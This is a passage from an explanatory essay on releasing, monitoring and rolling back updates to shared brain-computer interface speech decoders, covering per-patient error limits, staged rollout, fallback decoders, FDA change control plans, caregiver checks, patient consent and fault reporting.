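The group rule works only if the two patients belong to the same small group. If both are among the company's ten patients over 60, that group's mean rises from about 8.3% to 9.5%, but if they belong to separate groups of ten, both groups' means fall.

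The company needs both of the last two rules. A 25% ceiling alone would allow an update that raised a patient's error rate from 3% to 20%. A limit on each rise would block that update, but it would still allow the error rate to climb four points with every release, unless the company also compared each version with the best one that patient had ever had.

A limit on individual losses must allow for chance. Suppose each patient has 450 test words, and for a tenth of them one version is right and the other wrong. The measured change in a patient's error rate then has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Even if the new version left every patient's true error rate unchanged, a two-point limit would have a 98% probability of blocking it because at least one patient exceeded the limit by chance. With a five-point limit, that probability is below 2%. When a patient exceeds the limit, the developer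 can repeat the test on more sentences before looking for a cause.

Blocking the release also denies the other 38 patients a decoder that would make three fewer errors in every 100 words, or about 130 fewer a day for someone who talks as much as Harrell. The block should therefore start an investigation with a deadline. If the engineers cannot fix the problem by then, the company could offer the new version to the 38 and keep A and B on the old one, if it commits to maintaining the old version for as long as those two patients need it.

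### What replay misses

A stored recording shows how a patient's brain behaved with the decoder in use at the time. Suppose the old cursor decoder turned every movement ten degrees to the right, and the patient learned to aim ten degrees to the left. A new version without the error would look worse in replay, because it would send the cursor ten degrees to the left of the target. The patient might unlearn the habit in an afternoon or find the adjustment exhausting.

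Replay can also make a decoder look too good. Heavy smoothing removes jitter from a recorded cursor path, but it adds delay. A person using the cursor live would notice the lag, push harder and overshoot.

Tests on stored data and tests in live use can give different results, at least for controllers that read muscle signals. *Is User Calibration Still Necessary for Continuous Myoelectric Control?* (2026) compared six controllers trained only on other people's data against three calibrated to the user. Calibration raised accuracy on stored data by 17 to 31 percentage points. In live use, it did not significantly raise the share of tasks completed, and 15 of the 16 participants had poorer movement paths with it. A developer who relied on the stored data alone would have chosen the calibrated controllers.

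The effect may be smaller for speech decoders that show text only after a delay, since the user has less chance to correct a word halfway through.

Karpowicz and colleagues also point out that decoders trained on separate attempts at a movement can perform much worse when they run continuously, and that a benchmark may favour decoders that exploit the regular timing of its trials. A replay test should therefore include long periods in which the patient was not trying to say anything, to check whether the new version produces words when the patient is only listening.

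### Running the new version silently

The next step is to run the new version on the patient's live signals, without showing its output, while the patient keeps using the old version. This can reveal crashes, memory leaks and delays that a test on the company's own computers would miss. The developer should measure the total delay between the patient's attempt and the word appearing on the screen. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* notes that one voice decoder works in 80-millisecond steps, but that the step length is not the total delay.

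Silent running requires a computer with enough memory for two decoders. *Do Speech BCIs Need Larger Models?* (2026) describes a speech decoder called BEST that runs on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for devices such as robots. BEST needs at most 2.79 gibibytes of memory and takes about 216 milliseconds per inference, compared with 7.23 gibibytes and 1,190 milliseconds for a heavier design. Two copies of BEST would therefore need about 5.6 gibibytes, compared with about 14.5 gibibytes for two copies of the heavier design.

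In ordinary conversation, the software has no script to check the words against, but it can count how often the two versions of the decoder disagree, and the patient can say which was right for a sample of sentences. The count should stay low for most patients, so a sudden rise in one patient's count is worth investigating. The device can send the company only the counts, because the sentences are private.

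Silent running, like replay, cannot show how the patient will adapt to the new version, because the patient is still responding to the old version's output.

### Choosing the first patients

The first people to use a new version take a risk for everyone else. A company that asks for volunteers will probably hear from patients who tire slowly, live near the hospital and have another way to communicate. These volunteers can cope best with a bad update, but they may differ from the patients it would harm.

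If a company with N patients picks m of them at random for the first stage, the chance that the stage includes nobody from a group of g patients is

P(none) = C(N − g, m) / C(N, m)

where C(N, m) is the number of ways to choose m people from N. Suppose a fault affects patients A and B only in live use, so replay misses it. If the company starts with four of its 40 patients, the chance that neither A nor B is among them is 81%. If it then widens the release to 12 patients, there is still a 48% chance that neither has received it. And if the company deliberately chooses four men with spinal cord injuries, it cannot discover a fault that affects only women with ALS, however long it waits.

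The first stage should therefore include someone from each group listed in the subgroup audit, such as each implant type, diagnosis and language. The company can choose at random among the patients in each group who agree. It should not ask the same person to go first every time, and patients who refuse should lose nothing by it. One person per group is still a weak test. If a fault affects a third of women, a stage with one woman has a two-in-three chance of missing it.

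It would be wrong to try a new version first on patients who have no other way to communicate, but if they always go last, a fault that affects only them will not appear until the release seems finished. The company can still update them last but treat their first day on the new version as a new first stage, with someone in the room and the old version ready to run.

### Waiting, widening and rolling back

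The rarer the fault a company wants to find, the longer each stage should last. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs at random once in every 100 days of use, the company needs about 300 patient-days, which would take 75 days with four patients or 25 days with 12. Few companies will wait that long for every update, so they should state which faults their schedule is too short to reveal.

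The patient should choose when in the week to switch to an updated decoder. Constantin (2026) reports in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* that Harrell works full time with his decoder. A bad update on a Monday morning could therefore prevent him from working that day.

Rolling back to the previous version is harder for a BCI than for most software because the old encoder needs an adapter that matches both it and the patient's current signals. If the device refits only the new version's adapter, the old version's adapter will go out of date as the patient's signals change. The device should keep fitting both adapters with the same calibration sentences, which requires no extra effort from the patient.

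The company should decide in advance what triggers a rollback, such as an hour without usable output or a doubling of the error rate in the morning's prompted sentences. For new problems in people with implants, Tu proposes confirming the problem, identifying its cause, escalating it and recording the outcome, though this process still needs testing at several hospitals. Because a decoder is software, the company can restore the old version before it knows the cause. The patient should also be able to roll back without giving a reason.

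Engineers are tempted to skip release stages when a repair is urgent. Tandem's first fix for its insulin-pump app did not work for everyone, so even a repair should go through replay for every patient, which computers can do in hours.

### A fallback that does not depend on the shared model

Rollback helps only if the previous version still works. A server outage or a fault that has been in the shared encoder for months would disable both versions. Each patient therefore needs a fallback decoder that shares as little as possible with the main one.

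The backup decoder should have its own weights, trained from scratch on the patient's recordings, and no connection to the shared encoder, language model or update server. It can be simple. The ECoG implant user in the first section controlled applications with six commands, and six would be enough to call for help, answer yes or no and choose letters slowly from a menu. The decoder should run on a separate small computer in the home, with its own battery, and be able to start without an internet connection.

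A decoder of this kind still needs the implant, so if a lead breaks, the patient needs something that does not read the brain, such as an eye tracker, a letter board or software that recognises impaired speech. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) describes such software, a speech-recognition model fine-tuned for one person and run on an Apple desktop computer. The user presses a large button on a phone, speaks and presses it again, and the phone reads out the recognised words. On a local network this takes 1.85 seconds on average.

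Someone like Harrell, whose speech a trained interpreter can still understand, might be able to use such a system, but the button would stop many paralysed people from using it alone. The system also uses Whisper, the model that Boccato and colleagues adapted into BrainWhisperer. If a patient used both, the two systems might get the same rare names wrong, although a bad update to one would not reach a copy of the other stored at home.

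The patient must be able to switch to the fallback unaided. A "switch decoder" command is useless if the failed decoder has to recognise it. The device could switch automatically when the main decoder stops responding, but that would not help if the decoder kept running and produced nonsense. For that case, the patient needs a separate control, such as a sensor that detects a long blink or a small cheek movement. For someone with no reliable movement, the fallback could run all the time and monitor brain activity for one distinctive pattern. This could cause accidental switches, so the device should ask for confirmation.

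An unused fallback can break without anyone noticing. If it fails at random once in 1,000 days on average and a technician repairs it at the next test, it will be broken about 16% of the time with yearly tests, 1.5% with monthly tests and 0.35% with weekly ones. Weekly tests also catch drift, which can stop a decoder fitted in spring from working by autumn. The patient should do the whole test without help, from switching over to sending a message. The company should repeat the test after every update to the main decoder, in case the update changed something the fallback also uses.

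### Decoding on a phone

Until recently, accurate speech decoding required large language models and powerful computers, which made it hard to run locally. *FETTUCCINE* (Pandarinath, 2026) reports the first brain-to-text decoding on a mobile device. The system adapts speech-recognition models to read brain signals and produces text without a separate language-modelling stage.

The decoder's best word error rate was 4.39% on public recordings from one person with electrodes in the cortex. On a commercially available mobile device, it processed signals up to 370 times faster than real time, so it could process ten seconds of brain activity in as little as 27 milliseconds. Fine-tuning kept its word error rate below 10% on later days.

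This is good evidence that a home decoder, or a fallback, can run without a server. The evidence about daily use is weaker because the tests replayed recordings from a single person.

Running the decoder locally protects patients from outages, but it leaves other parts shared. Every patient's copy could start from the same speech-recognition weights, which someone else trained on other people's voices. The copies would probably receive updates from the same company, and a new version of the phone's operating system could stop all of them. Local decoding would shrink the server's row on a sharing map but leave the encoder's row unchanged.

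Pandarinath tested more than one family of speech-recognition model. A company could therefore build the main decoder from one family and the fallback from another, and measure whether they make the same mistakes. Pandarinath also used saliency maps, which show which neural features the decoder relies on most. If one patient's accuracy fell after an update, engineers could compare the maps from the two versions to see whether the new one had stopped using a useful electrode.

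*Time-Masked Transformers with Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for Neural Speech Decoding* (2025) argues that speech decoders should be light enough to run and adapt on the patient's own device, partly to protect privacy. This would also help with releases, because the device could run the replay test itself and send the company a single error rate instead of the patient's recordings.

### Protecting the update system

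Whoever controls the update server can change every patient's decoder, so the server needs more protection than any single device. The basic safeguard is a digital signature, which lets the device check that an update came from the developer and has not been altered. The device should refuse any update without a valid signature. However, an update can come from the developer and still be faulty, as CrowdStrike's was.

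The company should also restrict who can send updates. Two people should have to approve each stage of a release, and the server should reject any attempt to skip from four patients to 40. Support staff who need to see a patient's settings do not need permission to change the shared encoder.

The decoder should keep working offline, and it should install an update only when the patient or a chosen carer agrees. A patient who suspects a problem can then disconnect the device from the network without losing the ability to speak.

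Security and rollback can conflict. Many devices refuse to install old software, because an attacker could use it to bring back a weakness the developer has fixed. A BCI could instead accept a short list of signed older versions and drop a version from the list only when each patient has a safe replacement.

### When the company stops supporting the implant

Second Sight's Argus II implant gave people with the eye disease retinitis pigmentosa a crude form of vision. It received European approval in 2011 and FDA approval in 2013, according to Fierce Biotech's *Second Sight's bionic eyes have gone obsolete while still implanted, report finds*. More than 350 people worldwide received one, Science Friday reports. The company began phasing it out in 2019, came close to financial collapse and later planned to merge with a maker of drug-delivery implants. Upgrades and repairs were no longer available.

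Ross Doerr, one of the patients, said the company contacted none of them after its financial difficulties in 2020, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Bionic eyes obsolete tech leaves patients in the dark*. He told an interviewer that "lifetime support means the life of the company making the promise".

Pixel Envy's *Second Sight’s Retinal Implants Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* quotes IEEE Spectrum's account of another user, Barbara Campbell, whose implant shut down as she was about to go down the stairs in a New York subway station. After the phase-out, users whose implants failed this way could not count on a repair.

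If a BCI company shut down its server, every patient who relied on it could lose the ability to communicate through their implant. Software is easier to hand over than spare parts, so before the first surgery the company could give an independent organisation copies of the encoder's weights, the code that fits adapters and instructions for rebuilding the system. Each patient could also keep a copy of their own adapter and recordings.

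The deposit must include a way to sign new software. Otherwise, the signature check that protects patients from attackers would also block legitimate updates. An outside team should rebuild the decoder from the deposit once a year to confirm that nothing is missing. This work needs funding, as does surgery to remove implants that no longer function. Under Tu's framework, monitoring continues until an implant is no longer in use, so a company's support plan should last as long.

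### Writing per-patient limits into an FDA plan

In the United States, manufacturers often need a new FDA submission before they make a significant change to a medical device. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the FDA review certain changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the manufacturer can introduce each listed change without another submission.

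A plan could probably cover retraining the encoder on more recordings if its inputs, outputs and purpose stay the same. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024), which discusses the guidance's first final version, explains that changes should keep the device's intended use the same. Turning a text decoder into one that steers a wheelchair would therefore probably need a new review. A plan may sometimes cover use with an additional device or component, possibly including a new tablet. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also has a flowchart to help makers decide when a change needs a new submission.

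For automatic updates, the guidance recommends limits on what may change and a statement of how often. It also advises makers to consider the people who will use the device, including their race, ethnicity, disease severity, gender and age. This advice concerns populations. Nothing in it appears to require a limit for each patient, but a maker can propose one, and with 40 patients that is more practical than relying on group averages. The plan might read as follows:

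| Part of the plan | Possible wording for a shared speech decoder |
|---|---|
| Planned change | The company may retrain the shared encoder up to four times a year. Its inputs, outputs and intended use will not change. |
| Method | The company will replay at least 450 recent words from every patient. It will not release the encoder if any patient's word error rate rises by more than five points or exceeds 25%. If the encoder passes, the company will run it silently and then release it to 4, 12 and finally all 40 patients. |
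| Effects | A fault could reach all 40 patients. Each will keep the previous version, with an up-to-date adapter, and a fallback decoder that passed a test within the past week. |

An encoder that broke these limits would fall outside the plan. The second limit would need an exception for patients whose error rate was already above 25%, or a single such patient could block every future update.

The final guidance also has a section on version control (Al-Faruque, 2024, *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control*). Version control matters more for a BCI if some patients stay on an older encoder, because the company must know which version each person has when a problem appears.

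No American BCI company can use such a plan yet, because it takes effect only when the FDA authorises a device for sale. Until then, updates come under the FDA's separate rules for investigational devices. A company could still apply the plan's limits to updates during a pivotal trial and learn how often they block a release.

Ropes & Gray point out that it remains unclear how many and what kinds of changes a plan can include. The FDA encourages manufacturers to consult it before they apply, especially about automatic updates. It also recommends that the device's label describe the plan and each change for users, and that the public summary describe the planned changes and the tests they must pass. A patient considering surgery could then read how much decline in the decoder's performance the company would accept before withholding an update.

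## Detecting errors when the patient cannot easily report them

A patient whose speech decoder develops a fault may have to report it through the same decoder. If she tries to say "these are the wrong words" and the screen shows "these are the right words", her family will think the decoder is working. How easily she can correct them depends on how well she can still communicate without the implant.

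After each sentence, Harrell can look at on-screen buttons to correct the text or rate its accuracy. An eye tracker registers his choice without using his brain signals. In tests with large buttons, Card and colleagues found that he selected targets faster by gaze (2.59 bits per second) than with his cursor decoder (1.67).

A woman in Utrecht with a fully implanted ECoG system had fewer options. For more than three years, the BCI was her only way to initiate communication, according to Tu. Her use declined after about six years and ended 7.5 years after surgery, when control became unreliable, although investigators identified no technical malfunction. Someone who has lost all reliable movement is in an even harder position, because they must use brain signals even to answer whether the decoder is working.

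### How a weak signal becomes a fluent sentence

The language model that could replace the name Niamh with "need" can also reverse the meaning of a sentence. Suppose a patient tries to say "I do not want the operation", and the language model rates "I do want the operation" as 20 times more likely. With good recordings, the signals might fit the intended sentence 1,000 times better, so it wins by 50 to 1. If the recordings drift until the signals still favour the intended sentence, but only by 2 to 1, the wrong sentence wins by 10 to 1. The decoder would then give the wrong sentence a probability of 91%, if these were the only two candidates.

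Without a language model, a signal this weak would produce a jumble of sounds that any listener would recognise as a failure. Fluent errors are much harder to spot, as sample outputs from the non-invasive decoder in *NeuSpeech* (2024) show. One Dutch sentence, about fruity drinks at a party, matches the true sentence exactly. Another describes a drunk avoiding a bouncer, when the true sentence was about a company celebrating its tenth anniversary. Some other samples are visibly garbled, but a reader could not tell from the wording of these two which is wrong.

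Even researchers with access to the recordings cannot always tell what a patient meant to say. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* describes how the research team tried to establish what Harrell had meant in 1,189 conversational sentences. They asked him, considered the context and examined the phoneme probabilities, and could confirm the intended words for 77.8% of the sentences.

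Fluent errors can also get into the training data. Card and colleagues train Harrell's decoder partly on everyday sentences that he has marked as correct. If a tired patient accepts a wrong sentence, the decoder learns to connect those brain signals with the wrong words. A developer who later pools the recordings could pass the mistake on to other patients. Decoders with test-time adaptation don't have the patient's check, although *From Neurons to Conversation* notes that some learn only from their high-confidence guesses.

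### Testing whether the words come from the brain

The basic test is to show the patient a sentence, ask them to attempt it and compare the output. The choice of sentences matters because a language model can predict much of an ordinary one. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* points out that with names, negation and unusual expressions, the system must keep an unlikely choice when the patient means it. A tester could use pairs such as "please call my sister" and "please don't call my sister", along with odd but grammatical sentences such as "the plumber painted my soup". If the word error rate is 3% on common sentences and 25% on odd ones of similar length and sound, the decoder relies heavily on the language model. The tester should write new sentences each time, since the decoder may have trained on the old ones.

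Another test, used in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024), compares a model's performance on real EEG and on random noise. If the model does equally well on both, it may not be using the EEG. Some earlier evaluations hid this problem through teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct previous word before it predicts the next one. Nobody can supply that word in a real conversation. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) cites analyses in which some systems performed similarly on real EEG and noise with teacher forcing.

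The test is easy enough to run on implant decoders too. The developer can feed in recordings from one sentence and score the output against a different sentence, in which case nearly every word should be wrong. Recordings of the patient resting should produce no text.

To judge an individual sentence, the software should store the neural score and the language-model score separately. *Confidence-Ordering Reversal under Contextual Priors in Neural Decoding* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) shows a problem that can arise from keeping only the combined score. Zhang and Liu's decoder used MEG recordings of people listening to speech to pick the matching audio clip from 1,464 candidates. Adding information from the preceding moments raised its accuracy from 44% to 59%. They measured confidence as the gap between the two highest combined scores.

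Overall, a randomly chosen right answer had a bigger gap than a randomly chosen wrong one 87% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Zhang and Liu then took the cases where the brain signals alone had given the wrong answer, and compared the errors that context corrected with those that remained. When the right answer had ranked second or third on the signals alone, the corrected case had the bigger gap 70% of the time. When it had ranked between 21st and 50th, the figure was only 39%, so greater confidence went with a higher chance of error. Of all the errors that remained after adding context, 46.6% were cases where the right answer had ranked below 20th on the signals alone.

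Arithmetic explains part of this. When context corrects an error, the right answer's final lead, m, has an upper limit:

m ≤ αΔ − G

Here α is the weight given to context, Δ is the largest difference between any two context scores, and G is how far the right answer trailed on the brain signals alone. If context can add at most five points and the right answer was four behind, the right answer can win by at most one. One wrong answer can beat another by much more because it has no such deficit to make up. In one case, context lifted the right answer from 40th place to seventh, but a wrong answer ranked first, and the gap between the top two answers grew from 0.07 to 3.54.

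Rescaling the combined score cannot solve this, because it leaves the order of the gaps unchanged. The context score alone did much better. When the right answer initially ranked between 21st and 50th, it distinguished corrected errors from remaining ones 94% of the time. It was less reliable when the context came from a word-level language model, which is closer to what speech BCIs use. The experiment involved listeners choosing from a fixed list, not patients trying to speak, but the limit on m applies to any decoder that adds the two scores.

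### Monitoring during daily use

A short daily check with prompted sentences is the most direct monitor, and longer checks are more reliable. Suppose a fault raises a patient's word error rate from 5% to 15%. A check with five eight-word sentences and an alarm at five wrong words would detect the fault 74% of the time and give a false alarm on 5% of normal days. With 20 sentences and an alarm at 15 wrong words, it would detect the fault 99% of the time and give a false alarm on 1.5% of normal days. These figures assume that errors occur at random, but real errors cluster in difficult sentences, so both checks would be somewhat less reliable. Patients may also manage fewer sentences when they are tired, and the decoder may be least accurate then.

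The software can count the patient's corrections between checks. Harrell corrected 23,566 sentences, changing 12.7% of the words in them, but he left about twice as many uncorrected, rating them only "mostly correct". A correction count therefore misses many errors, and it can fall because a patient has given up. The company should also track deleted sentences and hours of use. In the Utrecht case, use began to decline more than a year before it ended. Disease progression can also reduce use, so a decline doesn't prove there is a fault, but it is a reason to visit the patient.

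Signal-shift alarms compare each day's recordings with the patient's usual range. Tu describes such measurements as "sensitive but non-specific", because a loose connection, a software change or a new filter setting can all cause a shift. If a real fault occurs on 1% of days, and an alarm catches 90% of faults but also goes off on 10% of normal days, only about one alarm in 12 is real. Nursing care can also cause false alarms. In home tests of one wireless BCI, most interruptions to the data came while caregivers were attending to the participant, for example turning him in bed. The alarms also can't detect faults in the language model, because those faults don't change the brain signals.

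A decoder can also give no answer when its confidence is low. Kim, Ko and Lee (2025), in *Confidence-Aware Neural Decoding of Overt Speech from EEG*, use several small networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. The developer then chooses how much accuracy to gain by answering less often. Zhang and Liu's decoder could answer with a short list of candidates, averaging about five or six. It answered 56.7% of the time using only the combined gap, and 74.5% of the time when it also used the separate scores. In both cases, about 92% of the lists contained the right candidate. A patient might find it very frustrating if a decoder gives no answer a quarter of the time, so a speech BCI could instead display doubtful words in grey and let the patient decide.

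Error-related potentials are changes in brain activity that occur within about half a second of a person noticing an error, so they can be used to detect mistakes without asking the patient to do anything. EEG picks them up most clearly along the midline near the front of the head, so electrodes in the speech area may miss them and the patient may need to wear a cap. Suppose a detector catches 80% of wrong words and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. At a word error rate of 5%, about 70% of its flags would be false. Tracking the share of words flagged over time would be more useful than relying on individual flags, because if the error rate rose to 25%, that share would roughly double, from 13.5% to 27.5%. The detector needs its own calibration and cannot catch errors that the patient doesn't notice.

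### When a monitor misses the worst-served patients

Suppose a company has 40 patients who each produce 100 sentences a day. It tunes its confidence monitor on 38 of them, for whom the decoder gets 5% of sentences wrong. The other two have weaker signals, and the decoder gets 30% of their sentences wrong. The language model causes most of those errors to get high confidence scores.

| | 38 typical patients | Two patients with weak signals | All 40 |
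|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sentences per day | 190 | 60 | 250 |
| Wrong sentences flagged | 171 (90%) | 24 (40%) | 195 (78%) |
| Wrong sentences missed, per patient | 0.5 | 18 | 1.4 |

The company could report that its monitor catches 78% of errors, but each of the two patients would have 18 unflagged wrong sentences a day, 36 times as many as a typical patient.

Zhang and Liu's results include an example of this pattern. They required at least 90% of their decoder's lists to contain the right candidate on the data used for tuning. But when the right candidate had ranked between 21st and 50th on the brain signals alone, only 50.8% of the lists contained it, even with the separate scores. These cases were difficult moments rather than particular people, but a patient with weak signals would probably have more of them. Zhang and Liu also cite Jones and colleagues, who showed that abstention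 can widen accuracy gaps between groups.

Alarms based on relative change have a similar weakness. If the alarm goes off when the error rate doubles, it will trigger at 6% for a patient who normally has 3% of words wrong, but a patient who starts at 30% could reach 59% without triggering it. The company should set each patient's alarm using that patient's own prompted sentences, include an absolute limit on the error rate, and report how many errors the monitor catches for the patient it serves worst.

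### A yes or no that does not pass through the decoder

Every patient should have a way to answer yes or no without using the main decoder. The blink or cheek sensor that switches to the fallback decoder could provide this. A patient with no reliable movement could answer through the fallback decoder, preferably running on different electrodes from the main one.

Repeating a question makes the answer more reliable if the channel's errors are independent. If each answer has a 90% chance of being right, the majority of three is right 97% of the time. Repetition does not help if the channel is stuck on "yes". Wilkins, Coffin and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the gap*, suggest asking the same question several times with slight variations to check a person's understanding. Reversing the question would also test the channel. If the patient seems to answer yes to both "Is this sentence right?" and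 "Is this sentence wrong?", the helper knows not to trust either answer.

Yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as "Is your sister called Anna?", can test a communication channel that nobody can observe directly. Random answers would be right on at least nine out of ten questions only about 1% of the time. The helper should include some questions whose correct answer is no, and ideally should not know the answers.

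The channel must also work at night. Aarnoutse, Branco and colleagues counted unintentional activations at night in an ECoG user with ALS whose decoder had been trained on daytime data. If a call signal goes off too often while the patient sleeps, caregivers may start to ignore it.

The yes/no channel matters most when other people are about to act on what the patient said. Before a doctor changes a treatment, a lawyer accepts an instruction or a bank makes a payment, someone should read the sentence aloud and ask the patient to confirm it through the independent channel. If one sentence in 12 is seriously wrong, as in Harrell's daily use, and the yes/no channel fails 5% of the time, about one sentence in 240 would be wrong but confirmed. A second, reversed question would reduce this to about one in 4,800, if the errors are independent.

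A decoded sentence that is missing only the word "not" can mean the opposite of what the patient intended, so the person reading it should spell out the consequence by asking, for example, "Do you want us to stop this medicine?" For irreversible decisions, the patient should confirm again on another day if time allows. A call for help should get an immediate response, without confirmation.

### What caregivers can and cannot check

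Caregivers are often the first to notice that something is wrong. Harrell's care partners spend about 20 minutes a day setting up his system, and they know how he normally talks. Research papers seldom describe this work in detail. Of 78 studies of implanted BCIs published between 2004 and June 2024, only 34 mention caregivers. Twenty-two thank them in the acknowledgements, 12 describe their part in running the equipment or the study, and six their role in consent. Caregivers may have done much more than the papers record.

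Caregivers are likely to notice decoding errors that produce strange sentences, such as the one about killer whales, but less likely to notice errors that produce plausible ones. A caregiver who expects the patient to ask for water will readily accept "I would like some water", and a language model favours that sentence for much the same reason. If the patient was trying to say that the water tasted odd, both the language model and the caregiver would fail to catch the error.

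Caregivers may also have their own interests. Wilkins and colleagues warn that a caregiver who interprets during the consent process could pressure the patient, leaving researchers unsure whose wishes they are hearing. The same could happen when a patient complains about care or changes a will. For such conversations, the patient should be able to choose another helper and use the yes/no channel with no caregiver in the room. In tests, the caregiver should not see the prompted sentence until they have written down what the decoder produced.

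Monitoring adds to the caregiver's workload. A company that asks for a daily check, a weekly test of the fallback and a written log should give the caregiver someone to call, and should not treat a missing log entry as evidence that nothing went wrong.

### Consent to updates and to pooling

A patient who agreed to surgery has not necessarily agreed to every later encoder, or to the use of their recordings in other people's decoders. Mass General Brigham's *Strategies to Strengthen Data Privacy for Brain-Computer Interface Users* lists "potentially conflated consent practices" and too much reliance on removing names among the weaknesses in current protection. A company could ask for separate consent to fit the patient's own decoder, add their recordings to a shared corpus, give recordings to outside researchers and install updates. Patients who refuse to share their recordings should still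 be able to have the decoder.

In American trials, much of this currently depends on the consent form. The Record's *As scientists show they can read inner speech, brain implant ‘pioneers’ fight* describes J. Galen Buckwalter, who has 384 electrodes in his brain as part of a study at the California Institute of Technology. He could not access his own recordings and objected that the consent form lacked specific privacy protections. The university said it was evaluating his concerns.

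Buckwalter is one of the participants who led the work on the BCI Pioneers Coalition's *OUR BCI* (2026), a set of recommendations that people with experience of implant trials developed with academic researchers. It covers 13 areas, including consent and privacy, and calls for work towards a binding code of practice. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the guidelines treat brain data as the participant's personal information. The coalition also wants participants to be able to see their data at any time and share it with their own doctors. This access would help detect faults, because a doctor could get an outside opinion on a decoder that the company insists is working.

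Harrell can turn on a privacy mode that stops the system from saving data. Sentences spoken in this mode cannot enter a training corpus, but nobody can check them for errors later. The software could still run a local error alarm that saves no words.

Before an update, the company should show the patient how the new version performed on their own recordings. It should ask for consent while the old version is still working, and confirm the answer through the yes/no channel. A patient may reasonably prefer a slightly less accurate decoder whose mistakes they know how to recognise. The consent form should therefore give patients the right to keep the old version or return to it after updating. It should also state how long the company will support that version and what would happen if it developed a security problem. In American trials, the FDA and the study's ethics board also review protocol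 changes, as Wilkins and colleagues explain, but neither review replaces the patient's consent.

### Reporting a fault and checking everyone else

The patient's doctor and the company's engineers should both receive a fault report at once, because neither can rule out every cause alone. A sudden loss of accuracy may come from a bad update, but it may also be the first sign of a seizure or an infection. In Tu's proposed pathway, the team addresses urgent symptoms first. If only the signals or the decoding have changed, the team repeats the measurement under matched conditions and checks the connections, power and software. If the change persists or remains unexplained, a clinician reviews it.

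With a shared decoder, the same report should also start a check on other patients. The company can use the sharing map to list everyone with the same version of the suspect component, and pause any ongoing release. It should then replay their recent prompted sentences and contact them directly, starting with those who have no other way to communicate. Silence from the other patients doesn't show that they are unaffected, because the fault may have stopped them from reporting it. Doctors at other hospitals should hear about a suspected shared fault before the company has proved the cause.

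Legal reporting deadlines are too long for this purpose. In American trials, an investigator has ten working days to report an unanticipated serious device effect to the sponsor and the ethics board. The sponsor then has ten working days to report its evaluation to the FDA, the ethics boards and the other investigators. Once a device is on the market, its manufacturer generally has 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again. A decoder that produced false sentences about medicines could meet that description, but it would be reported only if somebody noticed the errors. Wilkins and colleagues say that American regulation concentrates on safety before approval and pays less attention to long-term follow-up.

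Trials define safety in ways that can miss these faults. The main safety outcome in *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface* was a serious device-related event in the first year that led to removal of the device, death or permanently increased disability. If a decoder produced fluent but false sentences for a month, that would not count unless it led to one of those results. The trial also recorded other adverse events, and Tu reports that 35 of the 68 related to the device involved irritation or similar changes to the skin around the implant site.

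Tu's October 2026 review proposes a broader record for each patient, and several parts of it would help with decoder faults. The record documents a fallback tested before surgery and how much the patient relies on the device. It also lists start and stop dates for every software version, so that investigators do not blame the wrong version for a fault. Losing a function counts as a safety problem if it could cause meaningful harm or leaves the patient without an effective fallback. For each event, the team records how many participants it affected, how it was detected and how long the response took.

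The framework deals mainly with functions that stop or become unreliable. Its suggested minimum dataset has no separate entry for output that is fluent but wrong, and its event pathway does not include checking everyone who uses the same decoder version. A BCI company adopting it would need to add both.

MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device reports, could reveal a pattern across hospitals, but only if each report named the decoder version and the shared components. Tu warns that the database cannot provide failure rates because it does not reliably record how many people use each device or for how long.
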